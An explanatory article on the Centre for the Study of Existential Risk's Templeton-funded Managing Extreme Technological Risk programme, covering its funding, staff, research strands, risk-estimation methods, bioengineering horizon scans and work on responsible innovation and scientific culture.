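# Managing Extreme Technological Risk: the research strands, staff and structure of a Cambridge programme

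## What the programme was for, who paid for it and how it was divided

Managing Extreme Technological Risk was the flagship research programme of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, and CSER's founders worried most about those that new technologies might bring. From October 2015 the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) paid CSER to develop general methods for finding such risks, judging how much they matter and reducing them. Senior academics guided the programme's strands, and CSER hired postdoctoral researchers on fixed-term contracts to work on them. The programme shares its abbreviation, METR, with an unrelated group that evaluates AI systems.

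### A centre without researchers

The idea for CSER began in a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011, according to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015). The philosopher Huw Price shared the ride with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who told him that he now spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the risks of artificial intelligence seriously. Price later introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, whose book *Our Final Century* (2003) had already dealt with catastrophic risk, according to the University of Cambridge. Price (2022) recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that the three of them, with others, developed plans for a centre in spring 2012, and its website opened that June.

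The founders announced CSER publicly in November 2012, when it had no premises and no long-term money. According to the *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* of August 2013, a seed donation from Tallinn was paying for lectures, workshops and time to write grant applications. The first application went to the European Research Council in January 2013. It proposed a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Price, Rees, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as joint investigators. The bid passed two rounds of review. If it had passed the final round, CSER could have hired a full team in spring 2014. No team appeared that year, so the bid presumably failed.

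In April 2015 Hebden described CSER as a network of worried people and not yet a physical place. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. Until then the centre had mostly held seminars, met with policymakers and raised funds.

### What counted as an extreme technological risk

The programme used "extreme technological risk" to mean a risk of global catastrophe or human extinction that arises from technology, usually with a low or unknown probability. In the public summary of the grant, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the Cambridge team focused on catastrophic threats that developments in fields such as biotechnology and AI might soon pose, which it considered more direct than familiar dangers such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war. These technologies could give very few people the power to do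 catastrophic harm or, in the case of AI, put that power beyond human control.

The definition had loose boundaries. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists nuclear war, climate change and ecological collapse on its programme page alongside engineered pandemics and advanced AI, so "technological" covers the effects of human activity in general. Price defended some of this looseness around 2017 in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's film *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. He thought a sharp line between existential and merely catastrophic risks would not fit the interests of the researchers CSER wanted to attract. He still held that extinction was a special case, and used an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why. Most people see little difference between a disease that kills 98 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone, but the second also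 prevents all the generations that might have descended from the survivors.

CSER's first monthly seminar, in March 2015, dealt with a case of this kind. Researchers in the Netherlands and the United States had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, combined the small chance of an accidental release with a death toll that could exceed a billion, and concluded that each year of the work in one laboratory carried an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who had worked on the original study, answered that only such research could show which mutations mattered and whether governments should spend millions on preparing for a natural pandemic. There was little data on which to base an estimate, but Lipsitch told Hebden afterwards that the work would be too dangerous even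 if his figure were right only to within a factor of 1,000.

### Why the founders thought the subject neglected

Price's explanation is about reputation. In one of the 2012 conversations, he told Rees that some of the topics they had in mind for CSER looked "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered, since a serious risk might be neglected just because it looked flakey. They decided that CSER should be what Price calls a "reputational counterweight". The names of Cambridge and the centre's supporters would make neglected topics respectable enough for researchers to find out which deserved attention and which could safely remain neglected.

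Price published this account ten years after the event, but he had told Hebden much the same in 2015, that CSER had filled its advisory board with very well-respected people, including Stephen Hawking, so that it wouldn't seem flaky. He also told her that AI risk had become far more mainstream in two years and that CSER deserved part of the credit. CSER's share of the credit is harder to assess, because Hebden's article also reports that the founders of DeepMind and the team behind IBM's Watson had recently voiced their own concerns, and Price offered no way to separate CSER's influence from theirs.

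The application to TWCF, part of which Price reprints, made a more general argument. Following the historian Thomas Kuhn, the applicants wrote that science is conservative and that scientists feel strong pressure to work within the current paradigm. In most fields good unorthodox ideas are eventually accepted and the delay is tolerable, but with an extreme risk the delay might be disastrous. The applicants therefore stressed the harm that could come from "false negatives", real dangers that scientists wrongly dismiss.

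Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, said in his interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation that traditional funding bodies did not easily support research so far-reaching and interdisciplinary. In spring 2015, a prospective applicant known as Leplen on the forum LessWrong was unsure which university department such a subject belonged in, which journals would publish the work, or who would supervise a researcher whose field no senior colleague shared. Price answered that he expected CSER's researchers to publish mainly in the journals of their home fields, and so to raise awareness of these risks there.

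The founders were raising money by claiming that this work was neglected, and none of them supported the claim by counting papers or rejected proposals. Leplen had no such stake, and the confusion in those questions is decent evidence that academia offered no obvious career path for this work.

### The two-year project that came first

CSER advertised its first research posts on 22 March 2015, in *New research vacancies at CSER* (2015). The posts were for a project with a confusingly similar name, *Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk*, which was to last two years and employ up to four postdoctoral researchers. Price led it and Ó hÉigeartaigh managed it.

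In a fuller advertisement, *Postdoctoral researcher*, CSER divided its whole research agenda into two parts. The first was a general set of methods and protocols for identifying, assessing and mitigating extreme risks from any technology. The second was the analysis of particular risks, probably starting with AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering, virus research, systemic risks and biodiversity loss. The two-year project belonged mainly to the first part, and CSER expected later projects on single technologies to apply its methods.

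This order of work is based on the assumption that extreme risks have enough in common to share one toolkit. It also affected who could do the research. In his *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that CSER's first grants had focused heavily on philosophy and social science, and he expected later ones to bring in more people from the relevant sciences and technologies.

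The Templeton programme took over the general-methodology half of the agenda and three of the earlier project's subprojects, but it had a separate grant. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the two separately: £1.8 million for Managing Extreme Technological Risk, and £0.8 million, from combined sources, for the "complementary" *Towards a Science*. He drew the same distinction for prospective applicants in autumn 2015, in *New positions and recent hires at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The spring round had invited proposals from across CSER's interests, whereas the new posts filled specific places in a three-year, Templeton-funded project.

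In the spring, CSER wanted a philosopher or economist to develop a better version of cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's expected gains and losses on one scale. By October, it had widened the brief to include population ethics, small probabilities of very large payoffs, and uncertainty about moral values (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2015).

The two projects overlapped in staffing. CSER recruited Bonnie Wintle in the spring round to work on horizon-scanning, a structured search for developments that may become important but get little attention. Horizon-scanning was also a strand of the Templeton programme. By about 2017 Ó hÉigeartaigh was including it among the areas that the programme's own researchers covered, and CSER confirmed that it was a strand when it advertised the post again in 2018.

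### The grant and the preliminary model

The Templeton World Charity Foundation lists the award as number 0128, for $2,744,668, with Price as director and a term from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh's figure of £1.8 million is about the same sum at the exchange rate of the time. Work under the programme's name continued after the original term. CSER's 2018 advertisement, *Horizon-scanning and Foresight Research Associate*, offered funding to the end of August 2020.

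The applicants proposed to start from a "preliminary model" of the components needed to manage extreme risks, put some of it into practice, and refine it by learning from their successes and failures. They promised theoretical results, such as scientific papers, and practical ones, such as best practices for reducing risk. They also promised to enlarge the community of scholars, technologists and policymakers aware of the task.

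Price sometimes calls that last part "academic engineering", by which he means deliberately building a research community with links across disciplines, to government and to technology companies. The programme's working hypothesis, according to CSER's programme page, was that collaborative study within one centre with such links would uncover new insights and approaches.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in his interview that humanity has usually developed a technology, made mistakes and learned from them, but that with the most powerful technologies a single mistake might leave no chance to recover. The programme's plan to learn from failure could still work for its own methods, because a failed workshop or an unhelpful technique would waste only time and money.

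Neither the public grant summary nor CSER's programme page gives a standard for deciding that a component of the model had failed, or a way to tell whether one centre does better than the same researchers working in separate departments. The applicants' most ambitious hope was to substantially reduce the long-term risk of human extinction, which no one could measure in three years. The foundation seems to have accepted the work as exploratory, since it described the programme as a "pilot project" when it later funded a successor, *A Science of Global Risk*.

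### The strands and their leads

Price recalls that the application contained five subprojects, or strands. Four are easy to identify: horizon-scanning, evaluation, responsible innovation and the culture of science. The first three correspond roughly to the identification, assessment and mitigation of risks, which CSER had made the core of its general methodology. The fourth covered the norms, incentives and reputations that shape what scientists study and whom they believe, and so made the founders' worry about reputation a research question.

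| Strand | Question | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How well can cost-benefit analysis measure the importance of reducing extreme risks, and how should it change? | Partha Dasgupta, economist |
| Horizon-scanning | Which foresight techniques detect extreme technological risks early enough to act on them? | William Sutherland, conservation biologist |
| Responsible innovation | What would make the developers of powerful technologies more aware of risk and of their duty to society, without discouraging innovation? | Robert Doubleday, Centre for Science and Policy |
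| Culture of science | Is scientific practice badly suited to managing extreme risks, and would adjustments help? | Huw Price, philosopher |

CSER linked the first three names to these strands in spring 2015, for the two-year project. The evidence that each man kept his role under the Templeton grant is strongest for Dasgupta. In CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, an October 2015 advertisement for a post in the Templeton programme, the evaluation researcher was to work under his "direction and guidance". Sutherland's group collaborated with Wintle on horizon-scanning, and Ó hÉigeartaigh later described Sutherland as an adviser on the programme.

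Doubleday's position is less certain. Ó hÉigeartaigh called him an adviser to the programme too, but in the 2016 update he listed himself and Rees, not Doubleday, beside the strand on the responsible development of risky technologies. Rees and Doubleday had shared that strand in one version of the spring list, so Rees may have taken over the lead, or the two may have divided it informally.

In CSER's parallel advertisement for the culture of science strand, *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, the researcher was to report to Price. This proves little by itself, because the evaluation researcher also reported to him as the centre's academic director. The 2016 update is better evidence, since it lists Price as the only senior academic alongside the strand's researcher, Adrian Currie.

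Neither Price nor the foundation names the fifth subproject, and CSER does not name it in its advertisements. In spring 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh told Leplen that CSER had secured grants for several well-defined subprojects and would announce two more later. Those two and the three already public make up Price's five, and the culture of science was evidently one of the two.

The most likely candidate for the other is decision theory for AI, the mathematical study of how an agent should choose, applied to artificial systems. Ó hÉigeartaigh listed decision theory, horizon-scanning and responsible innovation among the areas covered by the five postdoctoral researchers whom the Templeton grant supported. Price and the researcher Yang Liu were working on decision theory for AI in 2016. The foundation also lists among the programme's outputs two decision-theory papers on whether an agent can assign a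 probability to taking an action while still deliberating about it.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that decision theory was not a subproject. A spring 2015 notice from the Long Now Foundation lists "policy and governance challenges" as a fourth topic beside the three advertised strands, although this could be a loose description of Doubleday's work at the Centre for Science and Policy. Rhodes's edited book *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* (2024), a retrospective on the programme, has chapters on all four known strands and none on decision theory. The grant may have paid for a decision theorist without making the topic a subproject, but only the full application would settle this.

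## Evaluating risks and scanning for new ones

### Where cost-benefit analysis fails

The evaluation strand set out to improve on cost-benefit analysis, in which an analyst weights each possible gain or loss by its probability and adds up the results. Its researchers first had to find where the method fails for extreme technological risks. In spring 2015 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also asked them to work out how much reducing such risks matters compared with other global priorities.

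Two calculations illustrate the difficulty. Both are invented examples and come from none of the programme's publications.

The first concerns time, because economists usually discount the future, counting a loss for less the later it comes. At a yearly rate *r*, a loss *L* that falls *t* years from now has a present value of *L*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. At 3 per cent over 200 years the divisor is about 369, so the loss counts for roughly 0.27 per cent of the same loss today. An analyst who applied that rate to lives would treat the deaths of 8 billion people 200 years from now as equal to about 22 million deaths today. Discounting makes sense for money, which can earn interest in the meantime, but it is much harder to justify counting a death for less because it happens later.

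The second concerns small probabilities. If a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8 million people gives the same toll, although only the first disaster would end humanity. The figure also leaves out everyone who might have lived afterwards. If they are included and the future could hold 100 trillion people, the same one-in-a-million chance amounts to 100 million lost lives, and almost any precaution seems justified. Philosophers disagree about whether people who will never exist should count at all. This question belongs to population ethics, which the strand also covered.

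The second calculation also depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which somebody has to estimate.

### How researchers put numbers on extinction

SJ Beard, who worked on the evaluation strand, studied how researchers arrive at such figures, first in a working paper with Thomas Rowe, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018). The full review, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. It rated ten methods on a four-point scale, from very low to high, against four criteria: rigour (making good use of the little evidence available), handling of uncertainty, accessibility (whether a small research group could apply the method), and utility (whether the results would help people choose policies and explain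 them).

| Method | Accessibility | Rigour | Uncertainty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | High | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Toy models and extrapolation | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Low | Medium to high | High | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | Very low | High | High | High |
| One person's opinion | High | Low to medium | Very low | Low |
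| Opinion surveys | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low | Low to medium | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | Low | Medium to high | Medium | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

The analytical arguments rely on almost no evidence about any particular hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument, which treats a person alive today as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Such a person is unlikely to be among the first 5 per cent, so the number of future people is probably not enormous. One author used this reasoning to put the chance of human extinction within 5,100 years below 2.5 per cent. Another arrived at a 20 per cent chance of extinction within a century. Beard and colleagues still saw some use for these arguments as a starting estimate, which matters more when there is little evidence to correct it.

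A second group of methods builds models from past events. The simplest count eruptions or asteroid impacts and extrapolate, or multiply the probabilities along a chain of events. For a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, the chain might be an infected worker followed by a failure of containment. Marc Lipsitch, whose estimate for altered bird flu had opened CSER's seminar series, used such a model with Thomas Inglesby. The virologist Ron Fouchier applied the same model to the same risk, and Beard and colleagues report that the two results differ by a factor of more than ten million. In 2015, Lipsitch had allowed for an error of only a factor of 1,000.

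Historical data are also limited because nobody could be alive to record an event that had killed everyone. Near-misses can fill part of this gap, and fault trees and Bayesian networks use more of this information. In a fault tree, an analyst works backwards from a disaster to the failures that could cause it, alone or in combination. A Bayesian network also allows those failures to influence one another, but the analyst must supply a probability for every such link, and nobody had yet built such a network for an existential risk.

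Opinion was much more common than any of these. About 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's judgement without a specific model, data or argument behind it. Averaging many opinions helps, but the averages may be inconsistent with each other. If a survey asks for the probability that superintelligent AI will arrive and the probability that it would then cause extinction, the product of the two median answers can differ a good deal from the median answer to a direct question about extinction by AI.

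The review therefore recommends more structured ways of questioning experts, above all the Delphi technique. Panel members answer a question separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and everyone may then revise. In a related exercise, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that could kill a billion people. They tended to dismiss the idea, but after he had them describe what such a disease would have to be like, all but one accepted that it was possible. They still refused to let him quote them because they feared for their reputations. This is a single unpublished exercise, but it fits Price's belief that serious scientists avoid subjects that look flaky.

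None of the ten methods was clearly the best. The three rated highest overall (Bayesian networks, adapted large-scale models and structured elicitation) are all difficult for a small group to use. Beard and colleagues were more worried about careless use of the easy methods. Researchers kept repeating weak estimates when better ones existed, and did not report their uncertainty because admitting it might make them look less credible.

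The ratings are themselves informal expert opinion, and there is no record of past extinctions to test them against. The review reported that no superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, had tried to estimate the chance of human extinction. Superforecasters have since done so in a tournament described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

### Baum's criticism and the social-contract alternative

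Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied to the review the same year in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum, 2020). He objected that the probability of a global catastrophe depends on its severity, so analysts must address both. Beard, Rowe and Fox had deliberately left severity aside. A nuclear war might kill a few million people or several billion, and whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on the toll and on how much damage civilisation can survive. An estimate of the chance of nuclear war includes neither. Baum's objection seems right, and Beard, Rowe and Fox come close to conceding it when they warn that some of their sources were estimating the chance of extinction, others the chance of a collapse of civilisation, and others the chance of a catastrophe with no defined level of harm.

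Baum also argued that good analyses would need large investments, because there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, and that analysts should design their work to support decisions. In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted the trade-off but maintained that the field could easily improve on both counts. Their claim is plausible for the weakest work, since their review cites evidence that one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improves forecasts, and writing down one's assumptions takes little effort. Baum's point holds for the best methods, which have low accessibility ratings in the review's own table.

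The reply also raised a problem with the term "existential catastrophe", which can describe a fact, such as everyone's death, or express a judgement that humanity has lost a future worth having. That judgement depends on one's values, so better forecasting cannot settle it.

Beard returned to the question of values in a chapter of Rhodes's 2024 retrospective on the programme, "Evaluating Extreme Technological Risk: A Social Contract Based Approach" (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2024). Philosophers in the social-contract tradition justify a rule by asking whether each person it affects could reasonably accept it, and they give less weight to totals. In the second illustration above, they would ask whether any of the 8 billion people could reasonably object to a one-in-a-million chance of death, given what they gain from the technology, rather than focus on the 8,000 expected deaths. The tradition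 has its own difficulty with extinction, because people who never come to exist cannot accept or reject anything.

Judging by its title, the chapter offers an alternative to standard cost-benefit analysis, while the review covers one of the inputs to it. Neither seems to be the improved form of cost-benefit analysis that CSER advertised for in 2015.

### The 2017 scan of biological engineering

All these methods can be used only after somebody has noticed a risk. The horizon-scanning strand worked on how to notice risks in the first place. Scanners look for early hints of change, known as weak signals, and do not try to predict particular events. Researchers who study invasive species often don't clearly separate scanning from prediction, according to *Trouble on the horizon*.

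*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) reports the strand's best-documented exercise. The 27 participants came from universities, industry, security and policy research, all in Britain or the United States. William Sutherland, the strand's lead, had developed the exercise's procedure with colleagues.

Participants first asked colleagues for ideas, and each then submitted two to five short summaries of issues that might substantially affect global society. The organisers wanted issues of similar breadth, because vague topics tend to score well without being useful. They circulated an example at five levels of detail. Research with both beneficial and harmful uses was too broad a topic, a single symposium on research that makes viruses more dangerous was too narrow, and the changing regulation of such research was about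 right.

After the organisers merged duplicates, 70 issues remained. Participants read them without names attached and scored each from 1 to 1,000 for "suitability", a blend of plausibility, novelty and potential impact over roughly the next 20 years. They also noted whether they had heard of each issue before. Because some people score more generously than others, the organisers converted every score to a z-score by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the standard deviation of that person's scores. A score of 800 from someone who averages 600 with a standard deviation of 100 becomes a z-score of 2, as does a score of 400 from someone who averages 300 with a standard deviation of 50.

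The organisers ranked the issues by average z-score, and participants could keep any that would otherwise have been cut. They kept two, and one later addition brought the shortlist to 34. Each participant then investigated three or four of these, usually outside their own speciality, so that someone other than the proposer would be informed about each issue.

The group met in Cambridge in November 2016, discussed the issues in turn and scored them again in private. It then merged one of the top 20 issues into another, which made room for the issue ranked 21st, and voted to replace brain-machine interfaces, which it considered outside the subject. Wintle and colleagues published the final 20 without a ranking because the scores were close. They placed five issues in the near term (under five years), ten at five to ten years and five further off.

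One issue in the middle group was information security in automated biology. Robotic "cloud labs" turn digital files into DNA with less and less human oversight, so an attacker who altered a file might cause a laboratory to unknowingly make a harmful organism. Researchers at the University of Washington had already used a strand of DNA to attack sequencing software, exploiting a weakness they had planted in it. The longer-term issues included "platform technologies" for pandemics, which are systems that scientists can quickly adapt to each new disease instead of starting afresh.

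Agreement within the panel was weak. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.150 in the first round. Only 48 of 210 pairs of participants had significantly correlated scores. Wintle and colleagues call the agreement substantial and highly significant, but statistical significance means only that it was unlikely to be chance. The weak agreement is a good reason to discuss issues before the second vote and to expect another panel to choose differently.

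### What the 2020 scan changed

In 2018 CSER advertised for a researcher to lead another scan, and Luke Kemp led the next one on bioengineering. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) began with 38 participants from six continents, half of them new. It used a broader definition of bioengineering and narrowed 83 issues to a shortlist of 41 and then to 20. Only 25 people attended the workshop in October 2019, and the participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia were among the absentees.

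The main addition was four secret devil's advocates. Two had instructions to propose more speculative issues, and the other two argued against the prevailing view at the workshop. Six of the first pair's nine issues reached the shortlist and four reached the final list, a better rate than for the other proposals, though nine is too few to prove much.

Discussion clearly affected the ranking. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 before the workshop. The organisers tried to limit proposers' influence on their own issues by asking them to keep quiet until three other people had spoken.

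The new list differed substantially from the old one. It included the malicious use of drugs that act on the brain, and the growing influence of philanthropists over what bioscientists study. Kemp and colleagues attribute the differences to the new participants, the broader definition and three years of events. All three changed together, so nobody can tell how much of the new list reflects developments in biology rather than the choice of participants.

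### What a list of issues shows about likelihood

Participants gave each issue a single score for plausibility, novelty and impact combined, so a place on either list does not show how probable an issue is. An issue may score highly because it is likely, because few people know of it or because it would change a great deal. A probable danger that everyone already discusses should score low. In 2017, Wintle and colleagues left out several topics as too well known, including the extreme risk from small groups with malicious intent and growing access to resources, which is a striking omission for a programme about extreme risk. They also left out some developments as too improbable or too distant.

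Kemp and colleagues considered asking participants to score the three qualities separately and to state their uncertainty. They decided against both, partly to keep the two scans comparable and partly because experts are poor at estimating their own uncertainty. Beard's review cites evidence that a few hours of training can correct this in most people. The advice from the two strands therefore conflicted on a point that a small trial could have tested.

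The 2017 panel put platform technologies among the subjects it expected to matter most after more than ten years. By 2020, many candidate vaccines for COVID-19 had come from platforms that scientists first developed for other diseases. As a rough check, this suggests that the panel picked an important subject but may have expected it to matter later than it did.

Kemp and colleagues also cite a review of a long-running Delphi study in health care, in which 14 of 18 predictions proved accurate. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about predictions of rare catastrophes, and a fair test would also count the developments that a panel missed. They suggest pairing future scans with systematic reviews of accuracy. Until someone does that, the lists are best used to decide what to investigate next.

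### A bibliography that machines help to update

Scanning for new risks also means reading work scattered across many fields, more than any small group can keep up with. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, describes CSER's response to this problem, The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), which the Templeton foundation helped to fund.

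The team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for phrases such as "human extinction" and "global catastrophe". Volunteers read titles and abstracts and labelled each publication relevant or irrelevant. A relevant publication had to deal explicitly with a risk of roughly 10 million deaths or more, the collapse of civilisation, or human extinction. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications, and at least one person had judged 2,313 of them relevant.

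The volunteers agreed much more about what to leave out than about what to include. Of the 5,961 publications that at least two people had assessed, 1,722 had at least one vote for relevance, but only 628 had two or more.

The team then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on 80 per cent of the labelled abstracts and tested it on the rest. The network converts the first 200 words of an abstract into numbers that reflect how the words relate to one another, and uses these to calculate the probability that the publication is relevant. Users choose the balance between recall, the share of relevant publications that the network finds, and precision, the share of its suggestions that are relevant.

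| Setting | Recall | Precision | Suggestions from 2,758 unread publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 |

On the most cautious setting, a reader can skip more than half of the new publications and miss about 4 per cent of the relevant ones, but about three in four suggestions will still be irrelevant. These figures measure how well the network matches labels on which people often disagreed, so they do not show that it recognises existential risk research beyond matching those labels. A person must confirm each suggestion before it enters the main bibliography, according to CSER's *About* page for TERRA. The search also misses many books, including *Our Final Century* by CSER co-founder Martin Rees, which is not in Scopus.

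TERRA came too late to support the founders' claim that the subject was neglected, and its results are mixed on that point. Shackelford and colleagues call the literature voluminous and found that the number of publications matching their search was growing exponentially, but that the relevant share was falling. These findings do not show whether the subject gets less attention than it deserves. Answering that would require comparing it with other fields and judging how much each one matters.

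CSER's 2018 advertisement for a horizon-scanning researcher mentioned a "web-based register of extreme technological risk" that the successful candidate would develop further. This was probably TERRA, which CSER ran and which was online by then. Kemp is the second author of the paper about it. But TERRA lists publications, whereas a register of risk would normally list risks, and neither the advertisement nor the paper connects the two names. A register of risks would be closer to the "Doomsday Database" that Shackelford and colleagues hoped someone would build, with evidence on the probability and impact of each class of risk. They admitted that it was difficult to see how to develop a bibliography into such a database.

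Such a database would need a way to group risks, and Shahar Avin, Wintle and others had proposed one in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018). Their scheme groups risks by which critical systems (such as food supply) a catastrophe would damage, how the harm would spread around the world, and why people might fail to prevent or limit it. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, value the scheme for shifting attention from single scenarios to the weaknesses that several scenarios share. For example, food reserves would help against both a volcanic winter and a crop disease, although the two have very different causes.

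## Responsible innovation and the culture of science

### Encouraging caution without discouraging innovation

The responsible innovation strand concerned how developers of powerful technologies could become more aware of risk without becoming less innovative. In October 2015 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk advertised for a researcher to study past attempts to govern technologies and to compare forms of regulation. Robert Doubleday connected the strand to Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, which brings researchers together with government officials, so the strand's findings could reach the people who write regulations.

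Four years later, CSER repeated the question almost word for word in *Research Associate in Responsible Innovation and Extreme Technological Risk* (2019). It now also asked how to discuss extreme risks in public without sensationalism, and suggested that the researcher might spend time in laboratories to learn how scientists work.

Lalitha Sundaram, a CSER researcher, examined the best-known precedent in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023). In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues asked scientists to postpone some of these experiments, although no one had been harmed, and as far as anyone knows the scientists complied. Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference in California agreed to match safety precautions to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment and to keep deferring the most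 dangerous ones. Their recommendations became the basis of American regulation.

Asilomar came close to what the strand was looking for, since most of the research could go ahead under safeguards. But some 150 molecular biologists attended with only a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and the organisers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. The meeting is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves to prevent accidents, but it reveals little about deliberate misuse. Sundaram argues that governance should include everything that steers a technology, including formal regulation, scientists' training and what their colleagues expect of them.

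Catherine Rhodes wrote the chapter on responsibility for biological risks in her 2024 retrospective on the programme. She had earlier listed, in *Avoiding Catastrophe* (Rhodes, 2020), what scientists can contribute. Her list covers misuse, which the Asilomar organisers left out. Scientists can uphold norms against misuse, take responsibility for safety and security, and press governments to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. They can also help decide how to handle information hazards, which are findings that could be dangerous to publish. This last duty may be the hardest to accept, because scientists build their careers on publishing.

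### How AI researchers put pressure on their employers

Haydn Belfield, also at CSER, studied the AI community while its members were trying to govern themselves. His chapter in the retrospective, *A Decade of Responsible Innovation by the AI Community 2012–2022* (Belfield, 2024), extends an earlier paper, *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020).

The earlier paper describes how researchers and engineers used open letters, boycotts and protests to influence companies and governments. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a letter, first published in 2015, about autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets on their own. In April 2018, 50 people pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they suspected it of developing such weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not develop them. That month, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against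 the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract.

Belfield offers two explanations for these successes. AI researchers formed an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and a policy aim. They entered the debate before governments had settled their positions. They were also hard to replace, so their employers had reason to listen. Belfield warned that both advantages might weaken as universities trained more researchers and the community became less close-knit. The 2024 chapter uses three analytical frameworks, one more than the earlier paper. The third is probably the "veto player" analysis from the earlier paper's appendix, which treats government, managers and employees as three parties who must all agree before military AI work can become widespread.

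Later events suggest that the employees' veto was weaker than it looked. Palantir and other companies continued the work on Maven after Google withdrew. The international talks on autonomous weapons that campaigners helped start in 2013 have not produced a treaty. Some voluntary commitments have become law. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which leading companies had first adopted by choice, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

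Most of the activism Belfield describes opposed particular uses of AI or called for more work on safety, so it provides little evidence on the second half of the strand's question, whether greater caution would discourage innovation.

### Why a real danger might look far-fetched

The culture of science strand was about whether scientists would take a warning seriously. In the grant application that Price reprints, the applicants argued that anyone who hopes to predict extreme technological risks must look far ahead and consider possibilities that seem far-fetched. Most of these would turn out not to matter, so researchers would need to consider many to find the few that did. The applicants therefore worried about scientists' conservatism, although they conceded that far more fringe ideas have failed than have proved right.

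CSER's advertisement for the strand proposed only to "tweak" scientific practice for this special task. One of the strand's topics was inductive risk, the idea that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whose work helped to inspire the strand, gives the examples of emergency doctors, who accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price applied the idea to extreme risks with the slogan "High stakes/low bar".

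### The reputation trap and the maverick room

Price uses the term "reputation trap" for how an idea's bad reputation can persist whatever the evidence. Once scientists have dismissed an idea as disreputable, anyone who takes it seriously risks the same label, so few respectable scientists examine it. People who already work on it may have new results, but their colleagues ignore those results because of the subject. The lack of respectable support then seems to confirm that the idea was worthless.

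His historical example is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, whose discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers was ridiculed before it won them a Nobel prize. The delay in accepting it presumably kept patients from better treatment for years. If they had instead identified an unnoticed route to a pandemic, a similar delay might have led to millions of deaths.

Price accepts that reputation usually helps scientists by sparing them much wasted effort. But he also told readers who thought him flaky that their reaction was a symptom of the trap, at least if they had not studied the evidence themselves. That conclusion is too hasty, because nobody can study the evidence for every strange claim, and a reader who relies on the judgement of experts may be behaving sensibly. Price needs a way to tell this reader from one caught in the trap, and he doesn't provide one.

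In April 2017 CSER and When Experts Disagree, a Dublin-based project on disputes between scientists, held a workshop called "Risk and the Culture of Science" at Trinity College, Cambridge. Several researchers whom the organisers called mavericks told philosophers of science about their experience of working on nanotechnology risk, AI risk, geoengineering and cold fusion. CSER hoped the workshop would be the first step towards a "maverick room", a safe space where scientists could explore unconventional ideas without the usual hostility.

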